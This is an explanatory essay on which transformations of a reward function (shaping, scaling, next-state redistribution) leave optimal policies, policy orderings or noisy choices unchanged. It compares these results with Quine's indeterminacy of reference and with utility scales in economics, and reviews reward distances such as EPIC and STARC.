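Changing a coin toss that pays 2 on either side to one that pays 10 on one side and −6 on the other doesn't change which policies are optimal, though a gambler might care a great deal about the extra risk.

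Redistribution also allows any change to the reward for a step that can't happen. If no action takes the robot from the dock to the workshop, the reward for that step has zero weight in every average, so the designer can set it to a million. If a reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute among the outcomes. Unlike shaping, redistribution depends on the transition probabilities, because 10 and −6 no longer average 2 if the coin is biased.

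### The same best policy or the same ranking

Shaping, scaling and redistribution all preserve the whole ordering of policies. Shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, scaling multiplies it by the same positive number, and redistribution doesn't change it. Other changes keep the same policies optimal but can reorder the rest.

Cutting the direct route's reward from 4 to 0 leaves the best choice unchanged but can reorder the others. If the depot also has a third exit, worth 1, the detour is still best at 5.4, but the direct route falls from second place to third.

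Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives exact conditions for both kinds of agreement, with the dynamics and discount factor held fixed. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies exactly when there is a function Ψ on states such that, for every state s and action a,

average of [R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others.

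If such a Ψ exists, then Ψ(s) is the largest value that the left side takes in each state s, because every state has at least one action that is optimal under R₁. The only function with this property in every state is the best return available under R₂. The actions that reach equality are therefore the optimal actions under R₂, and by assumption they are also the optimal actions under R₁. Conversely, if the two rewards have the same optimal actions, the best returns under R₂ serve as Ψ.

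A designer can use the condition to write new rewards. She can pick any value for each state, then choose rewards so that the optimal actions reach those values exactly and the others fall short by any amount. For the robot, we might pick 7 for the depot, −20 for the workshop and 0 for the dock. The reward for leaving the workshop must then be −20, and the reward for entering it must be 25, since 25 + 0.9 × (−20) = 7. The other two exits can have any reward below 7, and the robot will still take the detour.

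Far fewer changes to the reward preserve the policy ordering. Two rewards give the same ordering exactly when some combination of shaping, positive scaling and redistribution turns one into the other. Skalse and colleagues left this question for future work in 2023, and Skalse's thesis proves this result, assuming the agent can reach every state.

The ordering is so restrictive because it includes policies that randomise. Suppose the designer cuts the value of the direct route only from 4 to 3. The three routes keep their order, but a policy that tosses a fair coin between the detour and the third exit is worth (5.4 + 1)/2 = 3.2, so it now ranks above the direct route instead of below it. The ordering of all such mixtures therefore depends on how far apart the routes are in value, as well as on which is better.

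It follows that if two rewards order all policies in the same way, the expected returns under one are a positive multiple of those under the other, plus a constant. Scaling removes the multiple and shaping removes the constant, which leaves two rewards that give every policy the same expected return. Skalse then shows, by counting dimensions, that these two differ only by redistribution and further shaping. The rewards that give every policy the same expected return as a given reward form a flat space. The rewards obtainable from the given reward by redistribution, and by shaping that doesn't change the average return from the start, form a flat space inside the first with the same number of dimensions, so the two spaces are the same.

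Skalse also asked whether two rewards could order policies differently without ever conflicting, meaning that no change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. This is possible only if one of the rewards makes all policies equally good. Any other two rewards with different orderings rank some pair of policies in opposite ways, as the rewards of 4 and 3 do with the direct route and the coin toss.

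### How much of the reward behaviour determines

The size of each class is easiest to see in a small problem. Suppose a task has three states and two actions, never ends, and lets the agent reach every state. There are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations of state, action and next state. A reward function assigns a number to each combination, so the space of reward functions has 18 dimensions.

Each of the six state-action pairs has three rewards, one for each next state. Only the average of the three affects behaviour, so redistribution can change two of them freely if the third compensates, which gives 12 dimensions. Shaping adds three more, one for the potential of each state. The two kinds of change don't overlap, because redistribution never alters an expected return, while shaping alters it in every state whose potential isn't zero. Together they account for 15 of the 18 dimensions.

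The three remaining dimensions correspond to one number per state, which measures how much better the first action is than the second. Scaling the reward multiplies all three numbers by the same positive factor, so the policy ordering determines their signs and proportions but not their overall size.

If every action has only one possible outcome, as in the robot's task, the 12 dimensions of redistribution affect only rewards for steps that never happen. Only the three dimensions of shaping change rewards the agent could receive, so the figure of 15 can make rewards look more ambiguous than they are.

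Optimal policies determine much less. In each state, the first action is better, the second is better, or they tie, so there are only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible sets of optimal policies. Since there are infinitely many policy orderings, many of them must share the same optimal policies. Skalse uses this kind of count to prove that the optimal policies always determine the ordering only when there is one state and two actions.

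An observer may not learn even the full set of optimal policies. If the direct route also had a return of 5.4, a robot that always took the detour would still be optimal, but an observer couldn't tell that the two routes tied. To learn that, the observer would have to see an agent that sometimes takes each of the tied actions. Watching journeys reveals less than reading the whole policy, because an optimal agent may never enter some states, and the observer then can't see what it would do there.

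### What imperfect agents reveal

A common model of imperfect choice is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). The number β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. The odds between two actions a and b are then

exp(β[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]).

When the robot can take only the detour or the direct route, their Q-values are 5.4 and 4. With β = 1, the odds in favour of the detour are exp(1.4), or about 4 to 1, so the robot takes it 80% of the time. If the reward for the direct route were 0, the robot would take the detour more than 99% of the time. An optimal robot takes the detour every time in both cases, so only the imperfect robot's choices show whether the reward for the direct route is 4 or 0.

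Shaping still doesn't affect the agent's choices, because it lowers both Q-values by the same amount. Redistribution doesn't affect them either, because it leaves the Q-values unchanged. Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution. In the problem with 18 dimensions, the agent's choices therefore determine all three of the remaining numbers. These are enough to recover the policy ordering, which usually can't be inferred from an optimal agent's behaviour.

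Scaling the rewards now changes the robot's behaviour. Doubling them doubles the gap between its Q-values to 2.8, so it takes the detour 94% of the time. When *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) remarks that scaling is harmless, it accordingly refers only to agents that maximise reward with no further term in their objective. But an agent with the original rewards and β = 2 would also take the detour 94% of the time. The observer therefore can't recover the size of the rewards without knowing β from some other source, and β isn't known for human decision-makers.

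The results also assume that the agent chooses as the model describes. Skalse stresses that the relationship between human preferences and human behaviour is far more complicated than these models allow. An estimate of the gap between two actions could therefore be precise but wrong if the person's mistakes don't follow the pattern the model assumes.

### The same result in economics

Economists reached a similar result while studying people's choices over time. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a worker comparing job offers gets some regular benefit from each offer, plus a private shock that the economist can't see, such as a liking for the interviewer. The worker chooses the offer with the highest total, including future benefits. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped but lopsided, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as above.

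Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often derive that form from the maximum causal entropy model, in which an agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. This model differs slightly from the Boltzmann-rational one because the agent accounts for its own future randomness when it values an action. Kang proves that the economists' model and the entropy model are equivalent once their noise has the same scale and the shocks average zero. An observer with unlimited records couldn't tell whether a worker's choices varied because of unseen circumstances or a built-in tendency to randomise. Rawat (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, surveys both literatures and describes the same connection.

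In these models the reward usually depends only on the state and the action, which rules out redistribution and leaves only shaping. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this for the economists' model in 2002, and Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved it for the entropy model in 2021.

The proof is close to the one for optimal policies. The value of a state in the entropy model is V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), where the sum runs over the actions and the entropy bonus has a weight of 1. This is a smoothed version of the highest Q-value. Suppose two rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same choice probabilities. The gaps between Q-values must then be the same in every state, so Q₁(s, a) = Q₂(s, a) + B(s) for some function B. Adding B(s) to every Q-value in a state adds B(s) to the state's value. Each reward equals its Q-value minus γ times the average value of the next state, so

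r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = B(s) − γ × (average B(s') over the next states).

This is potential shaping with Φ = −B, averaged over the next states. The argument also works in reverse, so any such change leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

More data can't remove this ambiguity. Statisticians fit the model by searching for the reward that makes the observed choices most probable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that shaping a reward leaves this probability exactly the same, so the search can't single out one reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* therefore treats behaviour as identifying only the class of rewards related by shaping, and adds a convention to select one member.

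Most of these proofs assumed finite lists of states and actions, which excludes a robot arm whose joints can take any angle. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to very general spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The reward is again determined only up to shaping, except that it can also change on any set of states and actions that has probability zero, such as a single exact angle of a joint that moves smoothly through a range.

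## The view that both results show the same kind of indeterminacy

On one view, Quine's proxy functions and reward transformations that preserve optimal policies show the same kind of indeterminacy. Many ways of assigning referents to words would make exactly the same sentences true, and many reward functions would produce exactly the same behavior, so what we observe doesn't determine what the words refer to or what the agent is rewarded for.

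Nobody seems to have defended this view in print, so the case for it here combines Quine's arguments with papers on reward learning. The philosopher David Lewis probably came closest in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), which starts from Putnam's argument about reference and then shows that a person's behaviour similarly fails to determine her beliefs and desires. Lewis didn't discuss reward functions, and he thought further constraints removed the indeterminacy in both cases.

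### A hidden assignment and its observable results

An assignment here means either an interpretation of a language or a reward function. In both subjects, a function f maps each assignment to everything an observer could see. For an interpretation, f gives the truth value of every sentence. For a reward function, f might give the optimal policies. Assignments for which f gives the same result form a class.

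Skalse and colleagues use this setup to compare kinds of evidence about rewards. They call f "no more ambiguous" than another function g if, whenever f fails to separate two rewards, g also fails to separate them. Four reward functions for the delivery robot with its third exit illustrate this, again with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Reward function | Direct | Enter workshop | Leave workshop | Third exit |
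|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Shaped | 4 | 9 | −4 | 1 |
| Doubled | 8 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Cut | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

The four reward functions all have different Q-values. A Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 1 makes the same choices under the original and shaped rewards, but different choices under each of the others. The original, shaped and doubled rewards all order policies the same way, while the fourth orders them differently. The best policy is the same for all four. We can compute each later result from the one before it, so each step can lose information but can't add any.

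Some kinds of evidence can't be placed in a single ranking like this. Suppose a meter shows only the reward for entering the workshop. Its readings distinguish the shaped rewards from the original, but not the cut rewards from the original. The policy ordering does the reverse. An observer with both kinds of evidence can tell all the rewards apart except the original and the doubled rewards. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources always leaves less ambiguity than either leaves alone when each makes a distinction the other misses. They also found that most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities if the environment stays the same.

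The same comparison applies to the uses of a reward. Evidence is good enough for a use if every assignment that fits the evidence gives the same result. The policy ordering is good enough for choosing the robot's route, but not for predicting how often a Boltzmann-rational robot will take the detour, because that also depends on the size of the rewards.

A reward estimate can be valuable even when its use tolerates a lot of ambiguity. Rawat describes a project that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16–24%. A recommendation depends only on which route scores best, so two estimates that agree on the best route are interchangeable for this purpose.

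Applied to reference, the definition supports most of Quine's position. The difference between the ordinary interpretation of "London" and the one on which it refers to Everest is harmless for predicting which sentences people will accept, and for counting cities. It is harmless even for someone who asks in English what "London" refers to, because the answer "London" is correct on both interpretations. It would do harm only if someone needed the object itself, independently of any sentence about it, and Quine denies that there is any fact about which object that would be.

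### Two changes that cancel

The view can also point to a common mechanism, in which one free choice enters a calculation twice and then drops out.

A proxy function changes both the object a name refers to and the set of objects a predicate applies to, and the two changes cancel when we check whether the object is in the set. Similarly, the workshop's potential changes the rewards for entering and leaving the workshop by amounts that cancel in the detour's return.

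In both cases it is a mistake to make only half of the change, such as reinterpreting "London" to refer to Everest without also reinterpreting "is foggy". If we combine the original reward of 0 for entering the workshop with the shaped reward of −4 for leaving it, the detour returns −3.6 and the robot should go direct, even though both reward functions recommend the detour. On this view, asking whether the robot's real reward for entering the workshop is 0 or 9 is like asking what "London" refers to without saying what "is foggy" applies to.

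The two kinds of change also combine in similar ways. Applying two proxy functions in succession is equivalent to applying a single one, and shaping a reward twice is equivalent to shaping it once with the sum of the two potentials. Any change of either kind can be undone.

The cancellation is less complete for rewards. A proxy function preserves every truth value, whereas shaping lowers every return from a state by that state's potential. This doesn't change which route is best from a given state, but it can change which starting place looks best. With the original rewards, the best return is 5.4 from the depot and 6 from the workshop, so the workshop is the better place to start. Shaping leaves the depot's best return at 5.4 but lowers the workshop's to −4, which makes the depot look better.

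### What the reward theorems add

Quine's theorem covers one kind of evidence. Researchers have worked out what can be inferred about rewards from many kinds of evidence, and some of the results are unexpected.

A researcher can, for example, show a person two pieces of behaviour and ask which is better, instead of watching an agent. A common model assumes that people make more mistakes when the two returns are close. On this model, with β = 1, a person who has the robot's original rewards in mind prefers the detour to the direct route 80% of the time. If she compares a robot that only enters the workshop with one that does nothing, she is equally likely to choose either under the original rewards, but under the shaped rewards she chooses the robot that enters the workshop more than 99.9% of the time.

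So the researcher can detect shaping from this evidence, but not from watching the robot. Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons between arbitrary fragments of behaviour determine every reward exactly, except those for steps that can't happen. If the researcher can show only whole journeys from a starting state, shaping is again undetectable, provided that all the starting states have the same potential.

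A person who never made mistakes would reveal less, because her answers would give only the order of the returns and not the gaps between them. Those gaps determine whether a coin toss between the detour and the third exit is better than going direct, so her answers may not be enough to find the best policy when actions have random outcomes.

Calculations like these are possible for reference too, at least in a small domain. If London, Everest and the Moon are the only objects, there are six one-to-one functions from the domain onto itself, and since each object has a name, they give six different interpretations with the same true sentences. There are no others with that domain. One long sentence can state that there are exactly three things and list which names and predicates apply to each, and any interpretation that makes it true is one of the six. (This doesn't work for infinite domains,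 where the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem provides interpretations that no proxy function could produce.)

The framework also makes Quine's dispute with his critics more precise. Critics who think causal links help fix reference are proposing a second source of evidence, which distinguishes between interpretations that agree on the truth value of every sentence. Quine has to reply that this evidence isn't about meaning.

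### Planners and rewards

Proxy functions don't support Quine's stronger thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, so the view needs a separate counterpart for it on the reward side.

The theorems about rewards assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its rewards into behaviour, for example by always taking the best action. Observers don't know this about people, who are forgetful, biased and often wrong about the world. Dropping the assumption gives the best candidate for an indeterminacy of the same kind as Quine's. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use "planner" for the procedure, rational or not, that takes an agent from its reward function to its policy. A planner p and a reward R fit a policy π if p(R) = π.

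Here are three pairs that fit the robot's behaviour, without the third exit.

| Planner | Direct | Enter workshop | Leave workshop | Return, direct | Return, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest return | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Picks the lowest return | −4 | 0 | −6 | −4 | −5.4 |
| Follows a fixed routine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three robots take the detour. The first two would also agree in any other environment, because whatever has the highest return under R has the lowest return under −R. To agree with them everywhere, the third needs a routine that lists what the first robot would do in every situation the third could meet.

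There are many more such pairs. A greedy planner, which maximizes only the next reward, fits the robot's policy if the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. Any reward fits any policy, because one possible planner produces that policy whatever the reward is.

The differences between these pairs don't affect predictions of what the robot will do, but they matter to an engineer who wants to build a second robot that serves the same reward better. If the reward is R, the new robot should take the detour. If it is −R, the new robot should go direct, since −4 is more than −5.4. If the reward is zero, it makes no difference what the new robot does. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a forum post, draws a related contrast: the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends treating things as having beliefs and desires when this helps to predict them, while the post is concerned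 with attributing preferences in order to satisfy them.

The engineer can't avoid the problem by compromising. A policy's regret is the best available return minus its own. If the new robot tosses a coin to choose between the two routes, its regret is 0.7 under both R and −R, half the gap in return between the routes. More generally, a policy's regrets under R and −R add up to the gap in return between the best and worst policies, so at least one of them must be at least half that gap. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound of this kind, which Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward.

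Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with more familiar kinds of ambiguity. Doubling the rewards doesn't matter, because it doesn't change the order of preference. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch an optimal agent under all possible dynamics, but watching the robot in more places would not distinguish the three pairs in the table.

### Beliefs, meanings and desires

Anyone who interprets speech faces a similar trade-off. Whether a person accepts a sentence depends on what it means to her and on what she believes, but an observer sees only that she accepts it. Suppose a woman says "There's a wasp" whenever a hoverfly, a harmless insect with similar stripes, lands nearby. She may mean what we mean by "wasp" and mistake hoverflies for wasps, or she may use the word for both insects and be right every time. If we asked her whether wasps sting, our interpretation of her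 answer would also depend on what we take her to believe. Davidson concluded that an interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together.

We can reinterpret a speaker as radically as Armstrong and Mindermann reinterpret the robot. Suppose each of her sentences means the opposite of what we thought, and she believes the opposite of what we thought she believed. When it rains, she says "It is raining", but she means and believes that it isn't raining. For sentences containing "and" or "or" to mean their opposites too, "and" has to mean "or" and "or" has to mean "and", because denying "A and B" amounts to denying A or denying B. "Not" keeps its meaning. She still accepts the same sentences in the same circumstances.

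The two translations disagree about whole sentences, which a proxy function can't make them do. But the speaker still accepts "It is raining or it is not raining", which now means that it isn't raining and it is. Quine wouldn't accept a translation that attributes such an obvious contradiction to her. The robot that picks the lowest return is just as odd, since it does as badly as it can by its own standards. To rule out either reading, the observer has to assume that the speaker or the robot is roughly sensible.

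Lewis's argument shows that a similar trade-off arises even for someone perfectly rational. Lewis represents a person's beliefs by a probability for each possible world and their basic desires by a number for each world. Suppose a woman gives money to a distant charity and will never find out what happened to it. On the natural interpretation, she thinks it 90% likely that the money will feed children, which she values at 10, and 10% likely that someone will burn it, which she values at 0. On a perverse interpretation, she thinks it 90% likely that someone will burn the money, and she values burning it at 10 and feeding children at 0. Giving has an expected value of 9 on both interpretations, so if keeping the money is worth 5 to her, she gives it away.

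Lewis generalises this to any worlds that are alike in the person's evidence and behaviour. We can swap the probabilities and values of such worlds without changing what she should do. Lewis writes that "misassignment of content at one point compensates for misassignment at another". This could also describe proxy functions or shaping.

Theorems by Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage seem to contradict this. Philosophers widely take them to show that a rational person's choices can determine her beliefs exactly, and her desires up to a choice of scale. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, argues that there is no real conflict, because the theorems treat choices differently from how people actually make them. Schwarz (2012), in *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, explains that Savage's assumptions would require the donor to have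 a preference about every possible gamble, including one that guarantees a good outcome if the children eat and a bad outcome if they don't. Her choice between that gamble and the reverse one would reveal which she thought more likely. Schwarz doubts that people have all these options, but also suspects that a few further constraints might be enough to recover beliefs from bets. Lewis's indeterminacy is therefore less secure than the one about planners, which doesn't depend on which gambles are available.

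### Whether simplicity picks out the reasonable pair

The fixed routine with zero reward looks contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived theories in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler theories doesn't rule it out. They use Kolmogorov complexity, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

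Take the simplest planner and reward that fit a person's behaviour. A program that produces this pair needs only one short extra step to produce her policy, which is to apply the planner to the reward. Another short step turns the policy into a routine with zero reward, or into a greedy planner with a reward for following the policy. So these degenerate pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair, whatever that is. Changing any pair (p, R) into its opposite, which has the reward −R, takes little more than two minus signs. (All this assumes a programming language in which such steps are short. Someone could always rig a language so that the right answer was the shortest program.)

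The second half of the argument is that a reasonable pair, one that agrees with human judgements about what a person wants and where she goes wrong, is much more complex. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how large this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains the prices people would pay, but not how much of each price is a mistake. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and the same person may judge her own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

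Armstrong and Mindermann offer this half only as a conjecture, and it is open to doubt. Human behaviour may be complicated because a complicated reward and complicated biases produce it. The reasonable pair could then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs slightly more complex. The argument also seems to count equally against using simplicity in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions. We could instead treat the entire history as the initial conditions and add a law that does nothing, which would be at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation. Few physicists would give up on simplicity for that reason. Chomsky objected to Quine in much the same way, arguing that translation is no worse off than physics.

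Even if the reasonable pair is the simplest, its opposite is nearly as simple. The usual way to turn simplicity into probability halves a theory's probability for each extra bit of program length. If the minus signs add three bits, the opposite pair is still one-eighth as probable as the reasonable one, which is a serious risk for anyone who plans to act on the reward.

Several papers from 2026 bear on the result, but none overturns it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) appeals to Occam's razor in favour of a theory with no utility function. On this theory, people complete patterns they have learned from their society, and behaving rationally is one of the norms they learn. This single mechanism replaces two assumptions, that people maximise something and that they have a particular utility function in each context. The theory is close to the routine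 with zero reward, so a preference for simplicity may favour explanations without rewards.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that would leave exactly the same records of a person but in which different actions would be best for her. A procedure that uses only the records behaves the same way in both worlds, so its chances of being right in each add up to at most 1, and in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. The paper adds that we could use reliable statements of preference to tell the worlds apart. But to use such a statement, we have to know what the person's words mean and whether she is right about herself, which brings back the trade-off between belief and meaning.

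*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies agents that are still learning to act well. If we know only that an agent's regret becomes negligible in the long run, we can't conclude anything general about its preferences beyond its preferred action in each state. If we assume that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, we can bound the error in the inferred reward. But it isn't realistic to assume that people are perfectly Boltzmann-rational, because they would have to know the exact values of their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't justify them. They point out that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's motives and mistakes.

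Armstrong and Mindermann still write of a "genuine" human reward function. Someone who thinks rewards are indeterminate in Quine's sense has to deny that there is one. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) come close to this in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that there is no objective measure of how far a system pursues a goal, only of how well a particular formal model fits the system. A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, much as "gavagai" may apply to rabbits or to their parts. An experimenter can distinguish some of these goals by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first. But adding a condition to any goal produces a slightly different one, and Rajcic and Søgaard think it is very hard in general to establish which of the two the mouse has.

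## The view that equivalent rewards differ only as units of measurement do

On another view of the comparison with Quine, equivalent rewards are like readings of the same temperature on different scales. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius, or 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and both readings describe the same definite temperature. On this view, the choice between equivalent rewards is a matter of convention, and the real thing is the whole class of them, or the preferences that every reward in the class expresses. The agent's goals are then definite, though we can write them down in many ways.

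On this view, "equivalent" must mean that the rewards rank all policies the same way. Rewards that share only the best policy rank the others differently, so they express different preferences. A defender of the view would treat the question of which of these rewards an agent has as ordinary underdetermination, since an imperfect agent's choices would answer it.

### Utility has no natural zero or unit

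Economists have long accepted this kind of freedom. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered a person who ranks gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes. They proved that if her ranking meets a few consistency conditions, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

Suppose someone would rather visit Rome than Milan, and Milan than stay at home. We can set home at 0 and Rome at 1. To place Milan, we offer her a gamble between Rome and home, and adjust the odds until she likes it exactly as much as a guaranteed trip to Milan. If that happens at even odds, Milan has a utility of 0.5. Her choices put Milan halfway between the other two, but we picked the 0 and the 1, and could have used any other pair of numbers as long as Rome had the larger one. Her preferences therefore determine her utilities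 only up to a positive multiple and an added constant.

Davidson used this fact to explain why indeterminacy didn't worry him. Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, quotes his example: if the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how someone values three options, so do −17, −2 and +13. We get the second list by multiplying the first by 15 and subtracting 32, and both put the middle option halfway between the others. Nobody infers from this that the person has no definite preferences.

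### Shaping as a change of scale

Shaping can raise one reward and lower another, so it resembles a change of scale only when we compare the returns from whole trajectories, which are paths through states and actions. Skalse proved that shaping turns one reward into another exactly when their returns differ by the same constant for every trajectory from a given state. If the returns also differ by a positive multiple, the change combines shaping with scaling.

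We have already shown that shaping lowers every return from a state by that state's potential. To prove the converse, suppose a new reward raises the return of every trajectory from the depot by the same amount. Trajectories that follow the same path from the depot to the workshop get the same change from that path, so the change in the return from the workshop must also be the same however they continue. Each state therefore has its own constant change, and we can use minus that constant as its potential. The reward for a step equals the return from its first state minus γ times the return from its next state, so the new reward differs from the old one by γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is shaping.

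This lets us convert the robot's returns from "Celsius" to "Fahrenheit". We multiply all its rewards by 1.8 and then shape them with a potential of −32 at the depot and 0 elsewhere, keeping the discount factor at 0.9.

| | Original | Converted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 39.2 |
| Enter workshop | 0 | 32 |
| Leave workshop | 6 | 10.8 |
| Third exit | 1 | 33.8 |
| Return, detour | 5.4 | 41.72 |

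Every return from the depot is now 32 more than 1.8 times the old one. The return from the workshop is only multiplied by 1.8, from 6 to 10.8, because the workshop's potential is 0. The unit is therefore the same for all the states, but the zero point depends on each state's potential.

Suppose every room in a house had a thermometer with degrees of the same size but a zero placed at random. We could tell whether the kitchen was warmer today than yesterday, but not whether it was warmer than the bedroom. Similarly, shaping can change which starting place looks best. This may not matter, because the robot doesn't choose where it starts. If it chose between two places at a gate leading to both, it would be comparing trajectories that all began at the gate, and shaping would change their returns by the same amount.

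Next-state redistribution is harder to describe as a change of scale, because it raises the returns of some trajectories and lowers those of others. Someone who could choose the outcome of a random action would care about the difference, but the robot can't choose that outcome under any policy. We can call redistribution a change of units only if the preferences in question are between policies.

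### Statements that survive a change of scale

Measurement theory, which studies how numbers represent things, has a test for telling facts from artefacts of the scale. A statement is meaningful only if its truth value stays the same under every permitted change of scale. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" fails this test when temperature is measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If yesterday was 10°C and today is 20°C, the statement is true in Celsius but false in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 50°F and 68°F. "The temperature rose twice as much today as yesterday" is meaningful because it has the same truth value on both scales.

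The next table applies the test to the robot, using the original rewards, the converted rewards, and the earlier shaping that gives the workshop a potential of 10.

| Statement | Original | Shaped | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last step of the detour is rewarding | true (6) | false (−4) | true (10.8) |
| The detour beats the direct exit | true | true | true |
| The detour is worth at least a quarter more than going direct | true | true | false |
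| Going direct beats the third exit by over twice as much as the detour beats going direct | true | true | true |
| The workshop is a better place to start than the depot | true | false | false |

Only the second and fourth statements pass. People tend to make statements like the first when they examine a learned reward to find out what an agent wants, but on this view the first statement has no truth value until someone chooses the potentials.

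The test takes the permitted changes as given, but the set of permitted changes can shrink as we learn more. Physicists discovered that there is a lowest possible temperature. Measured from there, 20°C is about 4% hotter than 10°C, so it is meaningful, but false, to say that 20°C is twice as warm. The set of permitted changes to rewards could shrink in a similar way because, as we saw, a person's noisy comparisons between fragments of behaviour can reveal shaping that an agent's choices never would. A defender of the view has to explain why these comparisons measure something other than the reward behind the choices, or accept that potentials aren't always conventions.

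### Choosing one reward from each class

Fractions such as 2/4 and 3/6 have a standard form, 1/2. Researchers have looked for a similar form for rewards because comparing the raw numbers can be misleading. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward and a large multiple of it are far apart numerically but order policies identically, while a tiny reward and its negative are almost equal but order policies in opposite ways.

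Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC. It first replaces each reward R(s, a, s') with

R(s, a, s') + average of [γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where the researcher draws the states S and S' and the action A at random from distributions of her choice. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term, but it raises the term −R(s, A, S') by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The potential of s' cancels in the same way. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* works out what is left over, namely γ times the average potential of S minus γ times that of S'. This is zero if S and S' have the same distribution, as Gleave and colleagues require. EPIC then compares the results by their correlation, which ignores scale.

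STARC is a family of distances that also removes next-state redistribution. One way to do this is to pick a reference policy, work out the return V that it earns from each state, and replace each reward with the average of

R(s, a, s') − V(s) + γV(s')

over the possible next states. Let the robot's reference policy be to take the detour and then leave. Under the original rewards, V is 5.4 at the depot and 6 at the workshop. Both steps of the detour then get 0, going direct gets −1.4 and the third exit gets −4.4. The shaped rewards give exactly the same numbers. The converted rewards give −2.52 and −7.92 for the last two. STARC removes this remaining difference by dividing by a measure of size. If we divide by the gap between the best and worst returns, all three sets of rewards give −0.32 for going direct and −1 for the third exit.

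Some convention remains in the choice of reference policy. If the reference policy is to go direct instead, then before the division the direct exit gets 0, entering the workshop gets 1.4 and the third exit gets −3. The standard form shows which rewards are equivalent, but its individual numbers are no more meaningful than those of any other member of the class.

There is some evidence that removing these differences is useful. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards order policies the same way, and that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by following one reward instead of the other. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, they found that the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance otherwise calculated the same way. A distance that removed shaping but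 not redistribution could do about as well only if it gave little weight to unlikely steps.

Equivalence can be hard to recognise in practice. In a simulated robot-arm task, the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it should have been 0, but the estimate from samples was about 0.9. The estimated distance between the reward and its negative was 1.7. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues think noise in the samples inflated the estimates. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order.

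### A reward that restates behaviour

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that, in the entropy model of imperfect choice, the logarithm of the agent's policy, log π(a | s), is a reward that explains the policy. Each class of equivalent rewards therefore has one especially simple member.

With the original rewards and an entropy bonus of weight 1, the robot takes the detour about 79% of the time, the direct exit 20% of the time and the third exit 1% of the time. The natural logarithms of the exact probabilities are −0.23, −1.63 and −4.63. Once in the workshop, the robot can only leave, so that step has probability 1 and logarithm 0. If we use these four logarithms as rewards, every return from the depot is 5.63 lower than under the original rewards, but the detour still beats the direct exit by 1.4, and the direct exit still beats the third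 exit by 3. The new rewards are the original ones shaped with potentials of 5.63 at the depot and 6 at the workshop.

An observer can therefore find a reward in the class without considering the robot's goals, by counting how often it takes each action and taking the logarithms of those frequencies. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that this reward also gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same.

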